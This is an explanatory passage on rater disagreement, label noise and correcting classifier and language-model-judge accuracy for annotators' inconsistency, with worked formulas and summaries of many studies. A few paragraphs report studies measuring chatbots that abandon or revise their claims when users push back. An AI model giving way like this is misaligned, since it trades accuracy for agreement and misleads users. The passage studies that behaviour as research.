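Gordon and colleagues describe the ideal classifier's results as the highest possible scores. That is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which depends on how well a classifier ranks the comments. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher ROC AUC than one that gives only the majority's yes or no. The researchers test yes-or-no answers because a website must either remove a comment or leave it up.

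They checked their method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, treating each person's most frequent label as their stable view. Starting from one label per person, the correction closed 27% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy calculated from those stable views. For ROC AUC, it closed 36% of the gap.

The ideal classifier's accuracy was much higher on tasks with less room for opinion. It was 99.7% for choosing the meaning of a word and 91.1% for recognising objects in small photographs, compared with 79.5% for rating adult content and 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles. Only the adult-content data included repeated labels. For the other three tasks, Gordon and colleagues estimated flip rates by predicting each person's labels from those of similar people. On the adult-content data, that method gave a flip rate of 0.226, while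 the repeated labels gave 0.054, so the accuracy figures for the other three tasks are rough.

These results date from 2021, and the real model was a fairly simple neural network from an online competition. Current language models are far more capable, but better models don't change the ideal classifier's score because it depends only on the annotators' labels, which could differ with another group of annotators.

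### Two reliable panels that disagree

Whole groups of raters can also disagree consistently, as experts and crowdworkers did in Narayanan's 2026 comparison of their ratings of news summaries. Both groups rated coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The language-model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' average ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' average ratings.

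Noise in the crowdworkers' ratings can't explain this. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with either panel. A weak judge can't explain it either. Narayanan tested versions of Qwen2.5 that differed 64-fold in size. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the largest model did.

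The crowdworkers agreed with one another, but their ratings depended on the article being summarised, not on the program that wrote the summary. Sixteen programs had each summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between the programs explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings are therefore useless for choosing the best program, however reliable they are.

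Narayanan doesn't conclude that the experts were right. The experts also rated the summaries a second time after seeing one another's scores, while the crowdworkers rated them once and independently. Seeing those scores may have led the experts to correct some mistakes and adopt others.

### Separating stable differences from random error

In April 2026, Chew and colleagues published a statistical framework that separates more causes of a label than a retest can: how difficult the item is for everyone, an annotator's lasting tendencies, such as strictness, and momentary lapses, which all annotators have. For subjective questions, the framework adds each annotator's own stable interpretation of an item.

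Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed everyone's labels, including their own, and judged whether each label and its reason made sense, without knowing whose it was.

Whether error rates varied more between items or between annotators depended on how an error was defined. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30) or between the two rounds (0.22). When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, error rates varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Annotators often stood by labels that differed from other people's. Labels on ambiguous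 items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but the evidence is suggestive at best. In a third analysis, of whether annotators accepted one another's labels, differences between items (0.97) mattered almost as much as differences between the people judging (1.08), and four annotators are too few to estimate these differences well. Some pairs of annotators were also especially likely to accept each other's labels. The framework can show that such a difference is stable, but it can't establish whether the difference is justified. As the researchers acknowledge, two people might accept each other's labels because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both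 sentences.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied the same four annotators. A classifier given one label and its written reason identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers averaged 50 responses by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. It must have relied partly on writing style, since one annotator wrote longer explanations than the others. Chen and colleagues also trained language models to reproduce each annotator's individual habits, treating the other three people's answers as valid but less typical of that annotator.

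### Mistakes and differences of view

Whether a stable difference should count as an error depends first on whether the question has an answer independent of the rater's opinion. A rater who always denies that vitamin D deficiency can weaken bones is wrong, and a classifier that learns to preserve this rater's perspective will repeat the mistake.

For toxic comments, the case for keeping the disagreement is stronger, because no fact settles exactly where harassment begins. Gordon and colleagues object to dropping contested comments from a dataset, because people who hold the minority view will still encounter the classifier's decisions. Their own method doesn't protect those people, as they acknowledge. It gives every annotator one vote, so the easiest way to raise a classifier's score is to match the majority. It also treats an annotator's consistent misunderstanding of the instructions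 as a legitimate view.

The available evidence often doesn't show whether a rater who consistently differs from others is making an error or applying a defensible interpretation. In *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline for automated analysis*, eight experienced annotators used the same written definitions to mark when mice investigated, mounted or attacked each other. Two of them marked some behaviours as lasting far longer than the others did, and the researchers excluded those two from further analysis. If the definitions specified when an attack ends, the two were probably making a mistake. If not, excluding them removed a defensible interpretation and made experienced observers appear to agree more than they do.

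Harvey and colleagues argue that the remedy should depend on the cause, because wrong labels, ambiguous instructions and real differences of opinion can look identical in the data. They also point out that people can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. For example, someone who can't name the tree in a photograph can still see that the label "strawberry" is wrong.

Another way to test a repeated label is to compare it with the rater's own standards. Chew and colleagues imagine someone who considers sarcastic insults offensive but regularly fails to notice sarcasm. This person labels "Whatever you say, boss" as inoffensive on both passes, so their self-agreement is perfect, but the label is wrong by their own standard. The organisers of the counselling course could apply this test by showing the expert the 40 disputed recordings together with the course's rule about questions.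 If the expert withdraws the fails, they were errors. If the expert defends them, the organisers must decide whether to follow the rule or the expert before they can say which classifier is more accurate.

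## Estimating accuracy when self-agreement is known, and when it was never measured

If the organisers want to know how often the classifier matches the expert's usual label, they can work backwards from the score. Random errors turn an accuracy of *A* against the usual label into a measured accuracy of *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*A*, so

accuracy against the usual label = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

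Suppose the expert marks 100 of the 400 recordings again and gives 82 of them the same mark. The flip rate is then about 0.10, and the classifier's measured accuracy of 78% corresponds to (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 85%. The trainees' 70% becomes 75%. In both corrected figures, the expert's consistent errors still count as right answers.

For *K* categories, if slips are equally likely to land on any of the wrong ones, the formula is

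accuracy against the usual label = [measured accuracy − e/(K − 1)] / [1 − Ke/(K − 1)]

With three categories and the same flip rate, 78% would become 86%.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Dividing by 1 − 2*e* enlarges the sampling error. A score of 78% on 400 recordings has a margin of about 4 points either way, which the correction widens to 5. With a flip rate of 0.40, a 4-point margin would become 20 points.

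The flip rate is uncertain too. The retest of 100 recordings puts self-agreement between 74% and 90%, and that uncertainty alone puts the corrected accuracy between 81% and 90%. Combining both sources of error, assuming they are unrelated, widens the range to roughly 78% to 92%.

Lam and Stork, in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, express this loss as the number of noisy labels needed to match one perfect label. They assume a known mislabelling rate and labelling errors independent of the classifier's, and find that the number can be surprisingly low. Comparing sampling variances gives about 2.1 for the counselling example. The number is higher for very good classifiers, reaching about 7 when the classifier is 99% accurate and the flip rate is 0.05.

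*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* gives a probability distribution for accuracy instead of a single corrected figure, and does the same for precision, recall and F-score. This makes the uncertainty easier to see, but the method takes the noise rates as given, so wrong rates would still produce a wrong answer.

### When the correction fails

The formula is valid only if the expert's slips are unrelated to the classifier's errors. In the earlier example, the expert adopts the classifier's mark on 20% of recordings, which inflates the score to 82%. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.15 raises it to 96%, although the classifier matches the expert's usual label on only 90% of recordings.

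Lam and Stork also derive bounds for the case where the errors are related. Simple bounds that don't assume independence can be found by counting. At a flip rate of 0.10, the expert slipped on about 40 of the 400 recordings. The classifier matched 312 of the expert's marks (78%). If all 40 slips are among the 88 mismatches, the classifier gave the expert's usual label 352 times (88%). If all 40 are among the matches, it did so 272 times (68%).

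Slips that cluster on difficult recordings cause two further errors. The classifier probably does worse on those recordings as well, which makes the corrected figure too high. But clustering also raises self-agreement, so the organisers underestimate the flip rate and correct too little.

In the earlier example with flip rates of 0.05 on clear recordings and 0.25 on borderline ones, self-agreement is 76.5%, and the correction converts an observed agreement of 78% into an estimated accuracy of 88%. The actual accuracy could be from 86%, for a classifier perfect on the clear recordings, to 92%, for one perfect on the borderline ones.

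When the expert's inconsistency comes from coin flips, the corrected figure means little, because the recordings decided by a flip have no usual label for the classifier to match. Suppose the expert is certain about 64 of every 100 recordings and guesses on the other 36. Self-agreement is again 82%, so the correction gives 85%. But the classifier would match about 18 of the 36 guesses whatever labels it gave, so a score of 78% means it matched about 60 of the other 64, or 94%.

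### When nobody repeated the labels

Most validations include no retest, so the flip rate is unknown. The next table shows what the scores in the counselling example would mean at different flip rates, assuming that slips are independent and evenly spread.

| Flip rate | Self-agreement | Classifier (measured 0.78) | Trainees (measured 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
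| 0.10 | 82.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 74.5% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 68.0% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 0.22 | 65.7% | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A classifier that scores 78% could therefore be wrong on more than a fifth of recordings or on none of them. Testing it on thousands more recordings, each marked once, would make the 78% estimate more precise but would not show which row of the table applies.

The score does limit the flip rate. If the classifier has no access to the expert's slips, its expected score can't exceed the ceiling of one minus the average flip rate. That rate can therefore be at most 22%, even if the slips are unevenly spread. (Allowing for sampling error in the 78%, the limit is about 26%.)

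This limit also applies to the trainees, because the same expert marked their conversations. At a flip rate of 22%, the trainees' accuracy against the usual label would be 86% if the expert's slips are evenly spread, and it could not exceed 92% however the slips are distributed. The classifier's score therefore shows that the expert's slips can't account for all of the trainees' mismatches.

Blaming a disappointing score on noisy labels is an untested excuse until someone measures the noise. It also favors the worst classifiers most, because a lower score leaves room for more noise. At a score of 60%, the flip rate could be as high as 40%, so noise could in principle account for all of the classifier's apparent errors.

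The organisers can test this excuse. For a perfect classifier to score 78%, the expert would have to repeat only about 66% of their own marks. The crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment repeated 74% of theirs on average, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, on items chosen for being contested. It would be surprising if the expert were less consistent than all of them.

Even a small retest would narrow the range for the classifier's accuracy. If the expert re-marked 50 recordings and 45 marks matched the originals, the 95% interval for self-agreement would run from 79% to 96%. The classifier's corrected accuracy would then be between 79% and 87%, instead of between 78% and 100%, if we ignore the sampling error in the 78%.

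### How recent studies defend their automated judges

Several 2026 studies test a language-model judge by comparing how well it agrees with people with how well people agree with each other. If the figures are close, the researchers tend to attribute the judge's errors to the difficulty of the task. None of the three studies below reports how consistently a person labelled the same items twice.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* examined what chatbots do when a user challenges their answer. A judge decided whether the chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between categories.

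But the 0.52 comes from 320 responses and the 0.54 from the 100 that both experts labelled. The experts agreed on 69 of those 100, and the judge gave the same label as them on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). On the remaining 31 responses, where the experts disagreed, the judge can have matched at most one of them. Its average agreement with the two experts on these 100 responses was therefore at most 46.5%, far below their 69% agreement with each other.

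When the researchers asked only whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the experts' shared verdict 85.2% of the time. So judging how much the chatbot revised its claim is the hard part, but it seems much harder for the judge than for the experts. The researchers checked repeatability for three of the chatbots by generating responses five times, but the experts labelled everything in a single round.

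*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models abandon a position when a user raises philosophical objections to it, such as that nothing can be known for certain. GPT-4o judged whether each model had given way. On 30 responses that two people also labelled, kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between each person and the judge. Au and Noronha conclude that the error comes mainly from ambiguity in the labels rather than from a systematic failure of the judge.

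This comparison uses the same items for both figures, but there are only 30 of them. The 95% interval for the kappa between the two people runs from about 0.06 to 0.73. The conclusion also depends on why they disagreed. They gave the same yes-or-no label to 70% of the shared responses, and the judge matched a human label on 77.6% of a larger set of 152. If the two people have the same usual labels and differ only through random slips, their flip rate is about 0.18 and the judge's corrected accuracy is 94%. If each would repeat every label, no correction applies and the judge's accuracy is 78%. Having one of them label the responses again would help to decide between these explanations.

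The published table of the judge's errors is better evidence about systematic failure. The judge said the model had given way in 22 responses where the annotator thought it had not, and made the opposite error in 12. The judge may therefore report giving way too often, though an imbalance this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied how people's opinions of a language model change when it is advertised as better or worse than it is. The 162 participants used a model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three people scored 54 submissions from each task. The paper calls human agreement "the practical ceiling" for an automated scorer on such subjective criteria.

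Its own results contradict this. On the image task, the judge's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.575, but the correlation between two people was only 0.387. The two figures are also not comparable, because the researchers compared the judge with the average of three people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's scores. Overall, the two correlations look almost identical, at 0.301 and 0.298, and Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

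The reliability of the three-person average can be estimated from the correlations between individuals. This gives a rough ceiling for the judge and the correlation that one more human rater would be expected to reach with the same average:

| Task | Two people | Judge and average | Another person and average (expected) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
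| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

On the like-for-like comparison, the judge did slightly better than another person would on images and only about half as well on the other tasks. With 54 submissions per task, these differences could be due to chance. But the judge is well below the ceiling on all three tasks, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain most of its shortfall. (These ceilings are for predicting people in general, not one particular rater.)

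The same study used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort participants' messages into collaborative and directive ones. Kappa was 0.269 between its labels and the majority label of three annotators, and 0.506 among the annotators themselves. Morabito and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors can only have weakened the differences they found between groups, because the classifier had no information about how the model had been advertised to each participant.

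The argument requires the classifier's errors to be unrelated to group among messages with the same correct label, and hiding the group from the classifier doesn't guarantee this. On the acronym task, people who expected a weak model wrote longer messages. If the classifier tends to mistake long messages for collaborative ones, it would create a difference between the groups even without knowing which group each participant was in.

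A judge that agrees with each rater as well as the raters agree with one another, on the same items and by the same measure, may be a reasonable substitute for one of them. This doesn't show that the judge is as accurate as the labels allow. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement*, a paper on measuring agreement when items can have several labels, that agreement between annotators neither proves the labels valid nor sets an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

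### Estimating accuracy from several raters

*Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* (Lehner, 2015) proposes a method for using several experts' ratings to estimate a system's accuracy against the truth, even when the system is more accurate than the experts. The method assumes that each case has one correct answer, that raters work independently, and that more accurate raters can be expected to agree more. Lehner proves that these assumptions are guaranteed to hold only if all raters are equally accurate on every case and equally likely to make each possible error.

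The first step is to estimate the raters' accuracy. If each is right with probability *P*, two raters agree when both are right or both make the same mistake, so for *K* categories

agreement = P² + (1 − P)² / (K − 1)

This is the equation for a rater with equal flip rates, except that the truth replaces the usual label and a second person replaces the second pass. In Lehner's worked example, with ten cases, four categories and four raters, pairs of raters agree a third of the time, which gives *P* = 0.5.

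The next steps estimate how common each category is and then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct in each case. In the first case, three raters chose C and one chose D, which makes C 86% likely to be correct.

Finally, Lehner groups the cases by how probable their leading answer is and counts how often the system gave that answer. If the leading answer is correct with probability *g*,

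system accuracy = [(K − 1) × agreement with leading answer + g − 1] / (Kg − 1)

With two categories, this is the correction from the start of this section, with a flip rate of 1 − *g*. In the example, the system's estimated accuracy is 73%, although the raters are right only half the time. Ten cases are far too few for a real estimate, and most of the groups gave values outside the possible range, which Lehner set to 0 or 100%.

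Lehner tested the method in simulations with five categories and three raters. When the assumptions held and the raters were 60% accurate, 200 cases were enough for estimates to fall consistently within ten percentage points of the system's true accuracy. With 50 cases and raters who were 40% accurate, the estimates were nearly useless.

Lehner then let raters differ in skill, cases differ in difficulty and some errors be more likely than others. Most of these changes make raters agree more often than the method predicts, so it overestimates their accuracy and counts some of their mistakes as the system's. The method therefore tends to underestimate the accuracy of good systems. In one set of simulations, it gave an estimate of around 60% for a system with 90% accuracy when the raters had 40% accuracy.

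That caution doesn't cover misconceptions the raters share. If every expert on the counselling course counted "Have you tried" as advice, they would agree about those recordings, and the method would treat their mistaken rating as probably correct.

### Certifying that a classifier is better than people

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, calculate limits instead of an estimate. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one annotator being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. It follows that

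average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

where the average includes each annotator paired with themselves, counted as perfect agreement.

Xu and colleagues use the classifier's measured accuracy against the annotators' combined labels as a lower limit on its true accuracy. This requires that when a combined label is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the correct label as to give the same wrong one. If the classifier's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the classifier is more accurate than the average annotator.

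Xu and colleagues found that both assumptions held on artificial tasks with known answers, such as finding the most common colour among dozens of shapes. They then applied the method to published results. In one dataset, SNLI, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each of the 10,000 test items has five labels. The best model they considered, from 2020, scored 91.9%, above the annotators' upper limit of 90.4%. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the best model scored 97.1%, and the limit was 96.0%.

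They report 99.99% confidence that the SNLI model beats the average annotator, but they calculated this using 87.9% instead of 90.4%. The tighter figure leaves out the pairings of annotators with themselves. It approaches the proven limit as annotators are added, but isn't guaranteed to be a limit with only five. With 90.4%, the same formula gives only about 71% confidence.

The assumption about the classifier is also harder to accept for real tasks than for counting colours. A model trained on labels from similar annotators may have learned their shared mistakes. It would then often repeat a wrong label, and its measured accuracy would be too high to serve as a lower limit. Xu and colleagues couldn't test this on the real datasets, where the correct answers are unknown, and they recommend collecting some reliably correct answers to check. By "superhuman" they mean only better than the average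 annotator, who in these datasets was not necessarily an expert.

### Why one rater and one pass are not enough

Neither method works with the counselling course's 400 marks. Lehner's first step requires agreement between raters, but one rater gave all the marks. Xu and colleagues' formula can only pair the expert with themselves, which gives an agreement of 1. The upper limit on the expert's accuracy is then √1, or 100%, which does not constrain a classifier.

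A better formula wouldn't solve the problem. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that label frequencies mix annotators' errors with the true proportions of the categories and need not reveal either. If the expert passes 70% of the trainees, the expert's usual label might be "pass" on 70% of recordings with a flip rate of 0, 75% with a rate of 0.10, or 83% with a rate of 0.20.

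Adding the classifier's marks doesn't provide enough information either. The table of expert against classifier has four cells that add up to 400, so it contains three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the true pass rate, and two error rates each for the expert and the classifier. Adding a second rater alongside the expert would give seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough if all three make independent errors.

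The trainees' marks could in principle serve as that third source, but a classifier trained on the expert's marks is unlikely to make errors independent of the expert's. Two passes by the expert can't be treated as two independent raters either, because the expert's consistent errors appear in both. Lehner's formula would then estimate how often the classifier matches the expert's usual label, even when that label is wrong.

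## Labelling items again to raise the ceiling

The organisers could have the expert mark every recording three times and use the majority as the reference label. Random slips tend to cancel out over several passes, but a mistake that the expert makes every time will remain. How much the ceiling rises depends on whether the expert has occasional lapses or has no settled opinion about some recordings.

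### The majority of several passes

Suppose the flip rate is 0.15 on every recording. The majority of three marks differs from the expert's usual label only if the expert slips at least twice, which has a probability of

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.057 + 0.003, or about 6.1%

The ceiling therefore rises from 85% to 94%. A classifier that gives the usual label on 90% of recordings would score 85% instead of 78%, and trainees who do so on 70% would score 68% instead of 64%.

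A second pass alone doesn't raise the ceiling. When the two marks differ there is no majority, and choosing between them at random leaves 15% of the labels wrong. The expert needs to make a third mark only on the recordings where the first two differ, because a third mark can't overturn two that agree. That takes 400 + 400 + 102 = 902 marks instead of 1,200. At 15 minutes per mark, the first pass takes 100 hours, and the second and third marks take about 125 more.

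The gain is smaller when the slips are concentrated on some of the recordings:

| Marks per recording | Ceiling, 15% slips everywhere | Ceiling, 5% on half and 25% on half | Ceiling, coin flips on 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 94.8% | 74.5% |

The last column shows the earlier case in which the expert in effect flips a coin on 204 of the 400 recordings. Self-agreement is the same as when the expert has a 15% chance of slipping on each recording. But the majority of several coin flips is as random as a single flip, so the ceiling stays at 74.5% however many times the expert repeats the labelling.

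Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that majority voting helps most when labels are equally accurate on every item. It helps less if the expert remembers earlier labels, because a mistake repeated from memory can outvote a correct label.

### Averaging scores on a scale

When the expert scores patience from 0 to 10, the organisers can average the passes. Averaging *k* passes divides the variance of the random errors by *k* and leaves the repeatable part unchanged. If a single pass has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives

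reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The ceiling on correlation is the square root of this. For the expert with a reliability of 0.64, the results are:

| Passes | Reliability | Ceiling on correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Averaging in a second set of scores helps, unlike adding a second set of pass-or-fail marks, and it helps more than any later set. Averaging also works on recordings the expert finds difficult, because the average of many scores is stable even when the individual scores vary widely.

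### Telling lapses from coin flips

Before paying for more passes, the organisers want to know which column of the first table describes their expert. They can't tell from two passes, or even from three.

Let *p* be the probability that the expert passes a given recording, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. Two marks match with probability p² + q² = 1 − 2pq, and three marks all match with probability p³ + q³ = 1 − 3pq. The overall match rates therefore depend only on the average of *pq* over the recordings. That average is 0.1275 whether the expert might lapse on any recording or decides half of them by coin flip, so all three marks would agree on about 62% of recordings either way.

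Four passes can separate the two cases because an even split has probability 6p²q², and the average of p²q² is larger when the inconsistency is concentrated on a few recordings.

| Four marks | 15% slips everywhere | Coin flips on 51% |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 52% | 55% |
| Three against one | 38% | 26% |
| Two against two | 10% | 19% |

With 100 recordings, the organisers would expect about 10 even splits in one case and 19 in the other. That difference is usually enough to tell the two extremes apart, but most raters will fall between them.

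A quicker check is to repeat only the 102 recordings on which the first two marks differed. Having the expert mark each of these twice more takes 204 extra marks instead of 800. The two new marks should match on about 76 recordings if slips are equally likely on every recording, but on only 51 if the disputes come from recordings the expert marks at random. The organisers should mix in some undisputed recordings so that the expert doesn't realise that the others were chosen because their marks differed.

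### Second raters, discussion and clearer instructions

If the new marks match only about half the time, the organisers should spend the expert's time on something other than more passes. Their main options reduce different kinds of error:

| Method | Reduces | Leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More passes by the same expert | Random slips | The expert's habits, coin flips | Another hearing of each recording |
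| More raters | Random slips, personal habits | Errors the raters share | Scarce experts' time |
| Discussion to consensus | Slips and misreadings that someone notices | Shared errors, the influence of persuasive people | Joint meetings, loss of independent final labels |
| Clearer instructions | Uncertainty that a rule can settle | Lapses of attention, mistakes in the rules | Writing and testing rules, then marking again |

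Whether more raters are better than more passes depends on whose judgment the organisers want to predict. In the earlier example of patience scores, the experts' stable opinions only partly overlap. The average of one score from each of three experts would correlate at 0.82 with the view that experts share. The average of three passes by one expert would correlate at 0.73, and more passes could not raise this above 0.79. But if the organisers want to replace that one expert, the average of three passes would correlate at 0.92 with the expert's own stable opinion. Averaging one of the expert's passes with one score from each of two other experts would give 0.77, slightly worse than the 0.80 from the expert's single pass alone.

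Adding raters also does little if each of them is very unreliable. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, repeated nine labelling exercises in which five crowdworkers had checked whether the existing label of an image or text was correct. They compared the new majority votes with the old ones because they knew of no equivalent of the Spearman-Brown formula for majority votes. For one set of small photographs, individual labels had a reliability of 0.18 in the original exercise. The formula predicts about 0.52 for an average of five labels, but the majority votes had a reliability of only 0.38. In three sets of texts, the majority votes had reliabilities of 0.07 to 0.08, not significantly different from zero.

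These items were unusually hard because an algorithm had flagged them as probably mislabelled. More experienced crowdworkers did better on samples of up to 100 items from each set. The reliability of the majority vote rose from 0.07 to 0.64 for product reviews, though it hardly changed for one of the image sets.

Social scientists often settle differences between raters through discussion. *Survey Equivalence* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which several people label items independently, measure their agreement and then resolve the items they labelled differently. If their initial agreement was too low, they revise the training materials and try again on new items. This guarantees some minimum level of agreement but doesn't eliminate disagreement. A consensus label is also a single result from one group, so its reliability is unknown unless a second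 group repeats the process.

Of these methods, only clearer instructions can turn a random choice into a decision that one expert can repeat. Suppose the expert wavers on 204 recordings because nobody has said whether a brief suggestion halfway through counts as advice. If a new rule settles half of these cases, the ceiling rises from 74.5% to 87%. The expert must then mark the affected recordings again, and the new marks measure something slightly different from the old ones.

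Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) found in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that refining instructions through rounds of discussion raised kappa between language models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 across six tasks. This suggests that the models and people applied the revised instructions more similarly, but it doesn't show how much more consistently one person would have repeated their own labels, or whether the instructions were right.

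### More items or more labels per item

Labelling recordings again takes time that the expert could spend on new ones. If the organisers only want to know whether the classifier or the trainees match the expert's usual label more often, labelling new recordings is a better use of that time.

Suppose the expert can make 1,200 marks, and the classifier gives the usual label on 90% of recordings and the trainees on 70%. With three marks on each of 400 recordings, the expected gap between their scores is 17.6 points, with a standard error of 2.8. With one mark on each of 1,200 recordings, the expected gap shrinks to 14 points, but the standard error falls to 1.6. The gap is then 8.6 times its standard error instead of 6.3 times.

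Dorner and Hardt proved a general version of this for two classifiers that choose between two labels. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier. They conjecture that the same is true of small budgets, and found no exception in nearly five billion numerical combinations. The result can fail if the errors in the labels favour the worse classifier, if majority voting favours the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive. The last exception could easily matter on the counselling course, where every new recording needs another conversation between a trainee and a client.

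The theorem is only about ranking classifiers. To learn how far either one is from the ceiling, the organisers still need some repeats.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how well a few of a panel's labels predict the rest. Here too, spreading labels widely worked better than concentrating them on fewer items, in all 15 comparisons and significantly so in 14. In one dataset, the first additional label for an item reduced a measure of prediction error by 0.58 and the second by only 0.22.

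Other studies recommend many labels per item, mainly when researchers care about the whole range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, and found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few. Adding ratings per item helped most when the comparison measured how far each model's average rating was from people's average. When it instead counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped most, because small errors in an average rarely change which model is closer.

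*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categories. For each of five datasets, at most 1,000 labels in total were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Summarizing this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more items to measure accuracy against a majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

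*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), suggests that this advice about accuracy is too simple. The best number of labels per item for accuracy was 1 for toxic comments, 40 for chatbot safety and 100 for offensiveness across cultures. One reason these results differ from Dorner and Hardt's may be that the simulated models also answered each item several times, so more responses per item averaged out the models' randomness as well as the people's. Averaging out the model's randomness wouldn't help with a classifier that always gives the same answer.

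The follow-up also accounted for the same people having labelled whole batches of toxic comments. This raised the number of labels needed to compare the models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500, because one person's habits can affect many labels, and affect all of them when there is only one rater.

### Stating a score as a number of raters

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, the current version of the paper on survey equivalence, propose a way to make a classifier's score easier to interpret. They score the classifier against one rater at a time and average the results. They then score panels of one, two or more other raters the same way, using each panel's labels to predict the same rater's labels. A graph of the panels' scores against their size is a *power curve*, and the classifier's *rater equivalence* is the panel size at which the curve reaches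 the classifier's score.

In one of their examples, the rater equivalence is 1.96, so the classifier is better than one rater and almost as good as two. A fractional value such as 4.77 corresponds to asking five raters about 77% of the items and four raters about the rest.

This method allows for noise in the labels, because noise makes the held-out rater harder to predict for both the panels and the classifier. But if researchers combine a panel's labels badly, the panel scores too low and the classifier appears to match a larger panel than it does.

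Resnick and colleagues advise against scoring classifiers by majority vote when disagreements reflect legitimate opinions. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, a classifier that calls it offensive agrees with 60% of them. But as a panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to say "offensive", so the classifier's score against the majority approaches 100%. This objection is weaker when one expert's marks vary because of lapses, since the expert would not defend a lapse as a legitimate opinion.

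Rater equivalence requires several people's labels for the same items. With *K* labels per item, the largest possible panel has *K* − 1 members, so one rater's single pass leaves nobody to form a panel. The organisers could do a similar calculation with repeated passes by the same expert. With a flip rate of 0.15, one earlier pass predicts a new mark 74.5% of the time, and the majority of three earlier passes predicts it 80.7% of the time. At 78%, the classifier does better than one pass by this expert but worse than three. This comparison doesn't show how the classifier compares with other experts.

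### The AltRA-Test

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a test of whether a language model can replace one of several human annotators. The earlier Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label every item, but the new test works even if different people labelled different items and nobody recorded who they were.

The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It replaces one of the three with the model's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if there is good statistical evidence that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. If alpha among the human labels is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so any fall in alpha must be less than 0.04.

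Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With the best prompting method for each model and dataset, models passed in 95 of 201 cases. One image dataset had independent correct answers to check the verdicts against. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

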